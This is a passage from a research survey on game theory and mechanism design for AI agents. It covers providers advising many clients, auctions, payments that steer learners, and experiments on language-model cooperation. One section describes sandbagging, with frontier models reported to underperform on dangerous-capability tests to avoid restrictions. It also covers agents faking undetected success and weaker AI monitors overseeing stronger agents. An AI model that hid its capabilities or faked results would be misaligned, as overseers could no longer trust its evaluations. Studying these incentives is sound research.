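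### One model acting for many principals

A single model may also advise people on both sides of the same game. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, give the example of online advertising, where one bidding platform can act for several advertisers that compete for the same space. They treat the providers of such systems as the real players. In their model, each provider tells its clients what to do and tries to maximise their total payoff. The clients obey, and nobody knows which provider advises their opponent.

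If each provider serves only one side, for example only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. New equilibria can appear only when a provider serves several sides. Suppose a provider advises a share p of the players on both sides of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If it tells its clients to cooperate instead of defecting, each of them loses 1 but gains 3 whenever the opponent is also a client, which happens with probability p. The provider therefore prefers cooperation when p is above 1/3:

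| Providers' shares | Instructions | Clients' average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | The large provider's clients cooperate, the small one's defect | 2.7 and 3.7 |
| 60% and 40% | All clients cooperate | 3 and 3 |
| Four with 25% each | All clients defect | 1 each |

In the first row, the large provider's clients do worse than the small provider's. Shaki and colleagues prove that this happens in every Prisoner's Dilemma they consider if the large provider's share is high enough. In other games, such as one that rewards whoever is in the majority, a large share is an advantage.

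If clients can switch, they have a reason to move to the small provider. Once its share passes 1/3, it also gains by telling its clients to cooperate, and the difference in payoffs disappears. But a new provider with a small share would again tell its clients to defect.

A client of a cooperating provider could always earn 1 more by disobeying. The provider serves its clients as a group rather than being loyal to each principal. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that developers today mostly train models to be useful to the individual user, and they present their theoretical model as a view of what providers may come to want. A provider might also care about its market share or costs, and its payoffs would then differ from those of its clients as a group.

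When providers play repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation even with small shares. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for approximate equilibria between patient providers. The providers need to see only how their clients' opponents played, not who advised those opponents.

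## Designing rules and payments for trained agents

A platform that hosts other people's agents may not be able to choose their preferences or read their code, but it can set the rules under which they interact. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design such rules. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for a mechanism, meaning a set of rules, permissions and payments under which self-interested play produces that outcome.

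The textbook theory assumes that players know the rules, have fixed preferences that they alone know, and play best responses to each other. Training affects all three assumptions and also changes what a designer can use as payment.

### The revelation principle

Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and each thinks the other's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a first-price auction, each bids half its value in equilibrium. If one bidder does this, the other wins with probability 2x when it bids x. If its value is v, its expected profit is 2x(v − x), which is highest at x = v/2.

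The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and do the halving itself. The higher report wins, and the winner pays half of what it reported. Against an honest opponent, a bidder with value v that reports r wins with probability r and has an expected payoff of r(v − r/2), which is highest at r = v. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, with the same winner and price as before.

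The revelation principle generalises this example. If a mechanism has an equilibrium with a certain outcome, the designer can get the same outcome by asking the players for their private information and then carrying out their equilibrium strategies for them. Reporting honestly is then an equilibrium, although there may be others. A designer can therefore consider only mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

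### What training does to the assumptions

Learning agents don't need to know the rules, because they can adapt to the payoffs that the rules produce. But they then respond to the rules they were trained under. An agent trained in first-price auctions has learned to bid half its value. The honest version of the auction is equivalent in equilibrium, because agents report their full value and the winner pays half its report. But if the auctioneer switches to the honest version and an agent with a value of 0.8 keeps halving because it hasn't yet relearned, it reports 0.4 and pays only 0.2 if it wins.

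A payment that takes the form of training reward can change an agent's preferences, whereas a payment in the textbook model changes only what a player gets from an action. The agent may therefore keep doing what it was rewarded for after the payments stop. A principal can also misreport its own objective to its agent, as in the auctions between learning agents. Agents may not best-respond either, since learners adjust gradually and some are easy to exploit.

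The most important change may be in what counts as payment. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a developer can raise an AI agent's reward without limit and without spending money, but this holds only in training. A deployed agent with fixed parameters receives no training reward, and it may not value money. The designer can pay the agent's principal instead, but this works only if the agent acts on the principal's interest in money. The designer can also grant or withhold permissions, which motivate an agent only if it wants to do what they allow. Bergemann and colleagues treat permissions as an extreme kind of reward, in which a forbidden action earns minus infinity.

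### Capabilities that agents can hide but not fake

In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, the designer doesn't know what the agent wants or what it can do. The agent first makes a report, which can be anything the designer observes before deployment, such as an evaluation score or a track record. The designer then recommends a course of action and sets rewards or permissions that depend on the report. Finally, the agent learns more about the situation and acts.

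An agent can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one beyond its ability, so it can pretend to be less capable than it is but not more. A version of the revelation principle still holds, so the designer can consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly and then follow the recommendation. The proof works as in the auction, with one extra step. An agent that can pass for a weaker one can also send any message the weaker one could have sent in the original mechanism, so the new mechanism creates no new opportunities to lie. The designer must also deter double deviations, in which an agent underperforms on an evaluation and then misuses the permissions it gets as a result.

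Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. To model it, Bergemann and colleagues suppose the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The designer can only cap the action, as with a spending limit. When a cap of a restricts the agent, the action is up to b too high if θ is below the cap, and up to 1 − a too low if θ is above it. These errors balance at a = 1 − b, which is the best cap for a known bias.

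Now suppose that the agent is equally likely to be a weaker model, which can take actions up to 0.9, or a stronger one, which can take actions up to 1. If the stronger model has a bias of 0.2 and the weaker one 0.4, the designer wants to cap the stronger model at 0.8 and the weaker one at 0.6. The weaker model would like the looser cap but cannot pass the test for it, and the stronger model has no reason to fail, so testing works as well as knowing the model's type. If the biases are swapped, the designer wants the tighter cap for the stronger model, which will then fail the test on purpose. The test is useless in this case, and the best the designer can do with caps is to set the same one for both models, at 1 − √((0.2² + 0.4²)/2), or about 0.68.

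Developers' safety policies often require stricter safeguards for models that score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, which gives a biased model a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the loss of a capability. They add that if developers retrain or withdraw only the models whose misconduct they detect, selection could produce similar behaviour even in models that do not understand the incentive.

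### Coupling two agents' rewards

With two or more agents, a designer can use what each knows about the others. One method scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, an agent of type H thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, and an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. Under their scoring rule, each type earns 2/9 more on average by being honest than by lying. The designer can make rewards as large as it likes, so it can scale up the scores until no agent gains by lying, and so get any behaviour that the agents are capable of. But the designer has to know exactly what each type believes about the other agents, and no two types of the same agent can have the same beliefs.

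Another method corrects the agents' biases without asking for any reports. Two agents both know θ, and each agent i chooses a number aᵢ. The designer wants both numbers to equal θ and loses (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)². Agent i has a bias bᵢ, so it wants its number to equal θ + bᵢ and loses (aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)². The designer sees the numbers but knows neither θ nor the biases.

Suppose the biases are 1 and −2. Without rewards, the agents choose θ + 1 and θ − 2, and the designer loses 5. If the designer penalises both agents equally and heavily for disagreeing, they will both choose about θ − 0.5, the average of what they want. To bring them together at θ instead, the designer has to penalise the second agent about twice as heavily as the first, because its bias is twice as large.

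The designer can do this without knowing the biases if it knows how they are related. Suppose it knows that b₂ = −2b₁. Write D = a₂ − a₁ for the disagreement, and let η be a small positive number that the designer chooses. Bergemann and colleagues' construction then gives the rewards

r₁ = D²/2 − D²/(3η) and r₂ = D²/2 − 2D²/(3η)

The equilibrium follows in four steps:

1. Agent 1 adds r₁ to its own payoff. Setting the derivative with respect to a₁ to zero gives a₁ − θ = b₁ + D/(3η) − D/2.
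2. In the same way, agent 2's best choice satisfies a₂ − θ = b₂ − 2D/(3η) + D/2.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = η(b₂ − b₁), which equals −3ηb₁.
4. Putting this back into the equations cancels both biases and leaves a₁ = θ − D/2 and a₂ = θ + D/2.

With b₁ = 1 and η = 0.1, the disagreement is −0.3. The agents choose θ + 0.15 and θ − 0.15, and the designer's loss falls from 5 to 0.045. A smaller η reduces the loss further. The designer can also work out the biases from the remaining disagreement, since D = −0.3 implies b₁ = 1.

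Bergemann and colleagues prove that suitable rewards produce a unique Nash equilibrium of this kind whenever b₂ is a known, continuous and strictly decreasing function of b₁ that passes through zero. This is a strong assumption. If the designer relies on b₂ = −2b₁ but the biases are really 1 and −1, both agents end up about 1/3 too high, however small η is. If both biases are 1, the agents agree on θ + 1 and incur no penalty, so the error goes uncorrected. Two copies of one model could easily share a bias. The agents must also know each other's biases and weigh the designer's rewards against their own aims at a known rate. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases are not related by a known function.

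They also consider letting a weaker AI monitor set the rewards. The monitor can detect a stronger agent's bias but has its own bias. Giving the monitor more power lets it correct the agent more precisely, but towards what the monitor wants. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the agent's is 0.3 with probability p and otherwise 0. Their formulas imply that the designer does best to give the monitor only a veto if p is below about 9%, the power to restrict the agent's actions if p is between 9% and 12%, and full control of the agent's rewards if p is higher.

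### Steering learners towards an equilibrium

Learners in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium may settle on the bad one. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows how a designer who watches the play can prevent this with payments. The only assumption is that each agent's average regret, with payments included, goes to zero.

The earlier Stag Hunt shows how the method works. The designer promises a small bonus α to any agent that cooperates, plus 1 more if its opponent defects. An agent's payoffs become:

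| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + α | 1 + α |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant by a margin of at least α. When both agents cooperate, the designer pays each only α, because the larger payment is due only when one of them defects.

A smaller bonus costs less but is slower to change behaviour. Each defection adds at least α to an agent's total regret, so an agent with average regret ε defects in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds. The average payment to each agent is then at most α + ε/α. With α = √ε, both bounds shrink as regret falls. If ε is 0.01, for example, α is 0.1, each agent defects in at most 10% of rounds, and the designer pays each agent at most 0.2 per round on average. When average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, halving these bounds takes 16 times as many rounds.

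The total payment keeps growing even though the average payment shrinks toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general, because some no-regret learners can return to the bad equilibrium once the money runs out.

These payments eliminate the bad equilibrium, whereas potential-based bonuses leave every equilibrium in place. They build on Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of k-implementation, in which a designer promises payments that make the wanted actions weakly dominant, meaning never worse than the alternatives. In the Stag Hunt, the promise of 1 does this even with α = 0, and the designer pays nothing if both agents cooperate. That is enough for players who always choose a weakly dominant action. But two no-regret learners could keep defecting without the bonus α, because cooperating against a defector would earn them exactly the same as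 defecting.

Monderer and Tennenholtz also observed that a designer can get an outcome for free in this way only if it is already a Nash equilibrium. If the designer pays nothing when everyone plays as intended, each agent must already be playing a best response. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3. The designer would have to pay each agent at least 1 in every round to sustain it.

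To steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise, the designer may need to recommend actions as well as offer payments. Adding private recommendations lets the designer steer agents to any correlated equilibrium. Steering is harder in games with several successive moves if the designer sees only the moves that occur. Some choices come up so rarely that a promised payment must be very large to affect behaviour, so no fixed limit on single payments works for every game.

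### Learning what agents want by paying them

To set the payment in the Stag Hunt, the designer had to know how much an agent loses by cooperating with a defector. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a designer can find this out from agents that learn.

A no-regret learner responds to the whole history of payments. If a designer keeps raising the payment for one action until the agent switches to it, the agent may go on playing its old action long after the payment is high enough. Zhang and colleagues have the designer learn as well. In each round, the designer lowers the payment for whatever the agent tends to choose and raises the payments for the other actions, keeping the sum of all payments fixed.

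Suppose action A is worth 0.6 to an agent and action B 0.2, and the designer knows neither number. The designer starts by paying 1 for either action. The agent favours A, so the payment for A tends to fall and the payment for B to rise. The average payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, at which each action is worth 1.4 to the agent, including the payment. From the difference between these averages, the designer can infer that A is worth 0.4 more to the agent than B. The method works because the designer and the agent are in effect playing a zero-sum game, where the average play of no-regret learners approaches a Nash equilibrium.

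With several agents, the designer studies one at a time and pays the others to keep their behavior fixed. It sends each agent a private signal so that what the agent learned in earlier stages does not distort the current stage. The number of rounds grows with the square of the precision, so an estimate that is ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

The method measures only how an agent compares its own actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer would learn that each agent gains 1 by defecting, but not that each gains 3 when the other cooperates. The designer therefore couldn't tell a social dilemma from a game in which defecting hurts nobody. These comparisons are enough to compute equilibria and set payments, but not to judge which equilibrium is better for the agents.

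A designer with a stake in the outcome may be willing to keep paying. Suppose a platform earns 3 from each agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it pays each agent 1 per round, both cooperate and it keeps 4. Without payments, both defect and it earns 0. Zhang and colleagues define a correlated equilibrium with payments for such cases. They give an algorithm that first learns the agents' utilities and then steers the agents to the equilibrium that is best for the designer after payments. In the long run, no designer can guarantee itself more than it gets in this equilibrium against every kind of no-regret learner.

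### How a seller exploits simple learners

A designer can do much better against some learners, however. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who repeatedly offers an item to a buyer whose value for it changes from round to round. The buyer's algorithm is mean-based, meaning it rarely picks an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best option's. Exponential weights and several other standard algorithms have this property. The seller can take almost all of the items' value from such a buyer by giving items away at first and charging very high prices later.

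A simplified version with two options shows how this happens. In each round, the item is equally likely to be worth 25 or 50 to the buyer, who learns separately for each value. The seller divides the game into 12 equal periods, each with many rounds:

| Periods | Option A | Option B | Choice at a value of 25 | Choice at a value of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Free | No item | A | A |
| 7–8 | Price 100 | No item | A | A |
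| 9–10 | Price 100 | Free | B | A |
| 11 | Price 100 | Free | B | B |
| 12 | Price 100 | Price 100 | B | B |

The buyer pays 100 for an item worth 25 or 50 because its past gains from that option still outweigh its losses. When the item is worth 25, the buyer gains 25 per round on option A for six periods and then loses 75 per round for two, which brings its total back to zero just as option B becomes free. Overall, it pays an average of 25 per round when the item is worth 25 and about 41.7 when the item is worth 50. The seller earns about 33.3 per round out of an average value of 37.5, compared with 25 under the best fixed price.

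The buyer ends with no regret. At a value of 25 it breaks even, and always choosing A or always choosing B would have done no better. At a value of 50 it comes out slightly ahead, by exactly as much as if it had always chosen B. But regret is calculated with the prices held fixed, and the seller set those prices with this buyer in mind.

Braverman and colleagues' full mechanism gets arbitrarily close to extracting the buyer's entire expected value. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several competing buyers. Both mechanisms depend on getting buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them, which is a dominated strategy in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still beat the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time, but may fall far short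 of extracting the full value.

A buyer can protect itself with a different algorithm. Braverman and colleagues construct a no-regret rule, similar to those that eliminate swap regret, against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price in every round. A principal that uses a standard algorithm may therefore lose a lot to a seller who knows which one it is. This danger could matter in practice, since a 2015 study that Braverman and colleagues cite found that most bidders in Bing's advertising auctions behaved roughly like no-regret learners.

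The same danger exists outside auctions. A player's Stackelberg value is what it gets by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player respond. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan showed in 2019 that a player can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Other no-regret algorithms prevent the opponent from earning more than that value.

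### Contracts when the principal sees only results

The payments so far depend on what the agents do, but often a principal sees only the result and must pay for that instead. Suppose success is worth 10 to the principal. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time, but the effort lowers the agent's payoff by 1. Careless work succeeds 50% of the time and takes no effort. If the principal pays w for success, the agent is careful when 0.9w − 1 ≥ 0.5w, so w must be at least 2.5. At w = 2.5, the principal nets 9 − 2.25 = 6.75 on average, compared with 5 from careless work and 8 if it could observe care and pay 1 for it.

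If w is training reward, the principal has no reason to keep it low and can get careful work without giving anything up. The remaining problem is measurement. Suppose the agent can also fake success, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, and the test never detects the faking. Faking earns w − 0.5, which is more than the 0.9w − 1 from careful work at any w, and raising w widens the gap. Bergemann and colleagues note that a reward can depend only on differences the evaluator can detect.

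Contracts are harder to design when an agent acts over many steps, because a payment also affects which situations the agent reaches later. In 2024, Dima Ivanov and colleagues studied such contracts for reinforcement learners.

### Learning to design incentives

When several agents work under one contract, changing the payments changes the game among them, so the principal has to predict a new equilibrium for every contract it considers. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train a neural network to design the payments. In one example, two children can each help put up a Christmas tree. Their father sees only whether the tree is up, missing or burnt down, and promises each child a payment for each result.

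One network reads a description of the problem and proposes payments. A second network, trained beforehand, estimates the equilibrium that the payments lead to. This estimate changes smoothly with the payments, so the researchers can calculate which small adjustments would improve the outcome and train the first network accordingly. They use correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and when a game has several, they always choose the most random one. A single trained network handles two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

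Thoma and colleagues tested the method on contracts and on a scheduling problem, in which taxes encourage agents to spread their jobs across machines so that the last machine finishes sooner. They measured the gains with the network's estimate of the equilibrium and again with an exact solver:

| Average gain over no intervention | Estimated equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
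| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling, correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 |

The gains shrink in every case, and with exact correlated equilibria, only 52% of the contracts left the principal at least as well off as having no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the network that designs contracts exploits errors in the network that estimates equilibria, much as an agent exploits a flawed reward. They suggest continuing to train the estimating network on the games that the designing network produces. A further search starting from the designing network's contracts raised the exact gains to 0.29 and 0.52, so there were better contracts close to the ones it had found.

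Even the exact solver assumes that the agents will reach the most random equilibrium. Real learners may settle on a different one, and a contract that works well in one equilibrium can do badly in another. Steering payments could remove that uncertainty, but they require the designer to observe the agents' actions, and a principal who needs a contract cannot observe them.

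## How language-model agents play

A designer choosing payments or contracts has to predict how agents will respond. Developers rarely train a language model on the game it will play for its principal. Instead, the model gets the rules and payoffs in its prompt, and the simplest prediction is that it will maximise those payoffs.

This prediction now works well in single-round social dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise their own points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally, so each unit contributed returns only half a unit to its contributor. Claude Sonnet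 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, with or without reasoning, defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it mostly kept its unit in the public goods game.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than other models and free-ride on public goods. But in newer results, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected.

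Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning that earlier models wrote. If so, comparing today's reasoning and non-reasoning models would reveal little about the effect of reasoning training. A better test would compare one model before and after reasoning training. It would also need to vary the instruction that tells the model to maximise its own points, because a model that defects more after the training may only have become better at following this instruction.

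### Multiplying every payoff

Repeated games are harder to predict. One test is to multiply all the payoffs by the same positive number, which in theory should not change how the agents play. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and its victim 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for 10,000 games in all.

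| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | As penalties grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Falls, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stays high |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rises sharply |

The prompts announced the number of rounds, so the standard prediction is that models defect in every round at every scale. No model came close to that, and each model's cooperation rate varied across scales by more than chance would plausibly produce. Averaging over the models hides much of this variation, because some became more cooperative as others became less so. The average changed by only 15 percentage points, while three of the five models changed by more than that.

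The effect on cooperation also depended on the prompt's language. Within each model, it was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. Part of this difference may come from the wording, since the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward.

Telling agents that they were selfish sometimes made them cooperate more. Each prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more under the selfish instruction. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation, so perhaps some models took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogator, but that would not explain why the effect changes with the scale.

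Caring about the other player does not explain the scaling results either. If an agent adds α times its partner's payoff to its own, multiplying all the payoffs scales both parts equally, so its choices stay the same. A fixed dislike of betrayal would make an agent cooperate less at larger scales, but Grok and GPT cooperated more as the penalties grew. Defecting against a cooperator saves 2 points at the original scale and 20 at ten times that scale. In a single round, an agent that dislikes betrayal as much as losing 3 points would therefore cooperate with a cooperator at the original scale but defect at the larger one.

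*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large playing at three payoff scales. It too found that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs, and that the agents defected more near the end of the game.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The penalties experiment had one equilibrium outcome, which the models did not play. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) used a game that can have many equilibrium outcomes. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, everyone loses their remaining money with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each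 contributes 20 units, or an average of 2 per round.

For p below 1, the Nash equilibria follow from three cases:

1. If the pool falls short, anyone who paid something would have done better to pay nothing. The only equilibrium of this kind is that nobody pays, which leaves each player 40(1 − p) on average.
2. If the pool exceeds 120, someone could have paid 2 less without missing the target, so this is never an equilibrium.
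3. If the pool is exactly 120, a player who paid x keeps 40 − x. Paying nothing would have been worth 40(1 − p), so nobody regrets paying as long as x is at most 40p. Six such payments can add up to 120 only if p is at least 1/2.

Paying is therefore not worthwhile when p is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the players face a problem of equilibrium selection, in which the worst equilibrium is that nobody pays. The researchers had six copies of each model play each other and counted the games in which the players' average expected payoff was below that of the worst equilibrium:

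| Model | p from 0 to 0.4 | p from 0.6 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 93% |

The models fell short in different ways. Gemini's copies nearly always paid 2 in every round. That is the best possible outcome for the group at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.1 it leaves each player with 20, compared with an average of 36 if nobody pays. Grok's copies reached the target early but kept paying, which left them with little money. Qwen's copies usually paid 2 for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Six players who do this put in 108, miss the target and keep 22 each, which is worth 2.2 on average at p = 0.9. Never paying would have left each of them with 4 on average, and paying 2 in the last round as well would have left each with 20 for certain.

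People responded to the risk more than most of these models did. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. Four of the five models paid about the same at every positive risk, and the fifth, Grok, paid far more than its share.

A player who never pays expects at least 40(1 − p) whatever the others do, so in any game where the average payoff is lower, at least one player would have done better by deciding in advance to pay nothing. When all of a model's games are like this, its play cannot be a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the game in the prompt, and a better theory of equilibrium selection would not explain it. Assuming that the copies expect each other to decide alike does not explain the play either, because never paying guarantees the same minimum even if every copy does it. The analyst has to assume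 different payoffs or give up the assumption that the agents play best responses.

Changing the payoffs explains part of the data. A very cautious agent might prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40, and would then pay its share even at p = 0.1. But caution can't explain payments at p = 0, where there is nothing to insure against. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing in that case, but the other four models still paid between 18 and 37 units each.

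The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. In 1,000 games with five scripted partners, a model played a best response in only 186, and in all of those the best response was to pay exactly an equal share. Mixing models also made groups less reliable. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

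### Mechanisms that sustain cooperation

Since recent models defect when a dilemma offers nothing else, a designer may want to change the game. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see how those partners behaved before. In one version, they also see how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
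- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has delegated.
- Contracts: players can agree to pay each other depending on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the plans themselves and voted on which to use. In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, though repetition and reputation require future rounds to be likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The table gives each model's average payoff over all opponents and games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The reputation results are for the simpler version of that mechanism.

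| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
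| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best on average. A player can score above 1 under a contract because it can transfer payoff from the other players. Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts and lost out to models that defected. Mediation worked about as well as contracts for GPT-5.2 and better for Claude, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest.

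In 2025, Akata and colleagues studied language models in a range of repeated two-player games, and Fontana and colleagues found that earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than people do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the new experiments, repetition helped every model, and changing the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference to this effect. This is compatible with the theory, because grim trigger sustains cooperation in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever that probability is at least 1/2. A test below 1/2 would reveal more about whether the models take the future into account.

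Reputation was the weakest mechanism, and the models' behaviour under it is hard to reconcile with the theory. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. More information about past partners lowered the average payoff from 0.32 to 0.23. Cooperation also rose when future rounds became less likely, even though that should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation.

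### Choosing a model to play

A principal may have little control over a model's preferences but can still choose which model to use. Tewolde and colleagues treat this choice as a game in which each user picks one of the six models in the table and receives the average payoff that model earned against the models the other users picked. This resembles the preference-selection game, except that users choose from a short list and the payoffs come from observed play. Equilibrium analysis can apply to the users even if the models do not play equilibrium strategies.

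The researchers tested where such choices might lead by starting with equal shares of all six models and letting the more successful ones grow for 1,000 steps, using a form of exponential weights. Without a mechanism, average payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as defectors displaced the remaining cooperators. With repetition, mediation or contracts, average payoffs rose to at least 0.99. The models that spread cooperated under the mechanism and were hard to exploit. The researchers left out reputation because players change partners every round, so the results don't give a payoff for each combination of models.

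A model that did well early could do poorly later. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mix of models but the second-lowest at the end, because its payoff depended on which other models were present.

Selection does not always favour cooperation. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar analysis of the shared-pool game. An agent that pays less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, whether or not the group succeeds. In a population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid less than its partners. At p = 0.9, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30, agents that copy the highest earners also see other groups, and selection favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. The winner also depended on which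 models were available, so these results are hard to apply to a market with other models.

### Fitting a weight on others' payoffs

If the payoffs in the prompt predict badly, an analyst can look for others that predict better. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, fitted a payoff function to agents based on Gemini Pro. Besides its own payoff π₁, agent 1 gives weight θ to the other agent's payoff and dislikes choosing a different action from the other agent:

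V₁ = π₁ + θ · π₂ − (γ/2) · (x₁ − x₂)²

In one of their games, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and firm 1 earns x₁ · (15 − x₁ − x₂). In the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. They would do best together by producing 3.75 each and earning about 28.1. If agent 1's quantity maximises V₁, then

(15 − 2x₁ − x₂) − θ · x₂ − γ · (x₁ − x₂) = 0

Both agents began with a quantity of 5. Agent 1 then cut its quantity to 4 while the other stayed at 5, which gives θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4 if γ is zero. By the fifth round both produced 3.75, which corresponds to θ = 1, as if each valued the other's payoff as much as its own.

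This θ does not look like a stable preference. Yao and colleagues found that it fell to about zero when the other agent raised its quantity, rose again when that agent cut back, and shrank as the end of the game approached. In the last round, one agent played exactly the best response for its own payoff. An agent that valued the other's payoff would have no reason to stop cooperating then. A self-interested agent that cooperates only while cooperation brings future benefits would behave much as these agents did.

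The fit is also too flexible to be a strong test. In one round, the researchers had the other agent produce 5.625, and agent 1 chose 5. They interpret this as θ = 0 and γ = 1, but θ = 0.5 and γ = 5.5 fit that single choice equally well. They report no test on choices left out of the fit, whereas a test of that kind predicted which objects maze agents would prefer.

The prompt may account for some of the cooperation. Yao and colleagues print one example prompt, from their other game, in which they tell agents that lower bids would benefit everyone and instruct them to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff played best responses and converged on the Nash equilibrium.

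### Preferences, mistakes and recall

Agents may play differently from the prediction because they care about others' payoffs, make mistakes, or repeat what they learned from textbook discussions of similar games.

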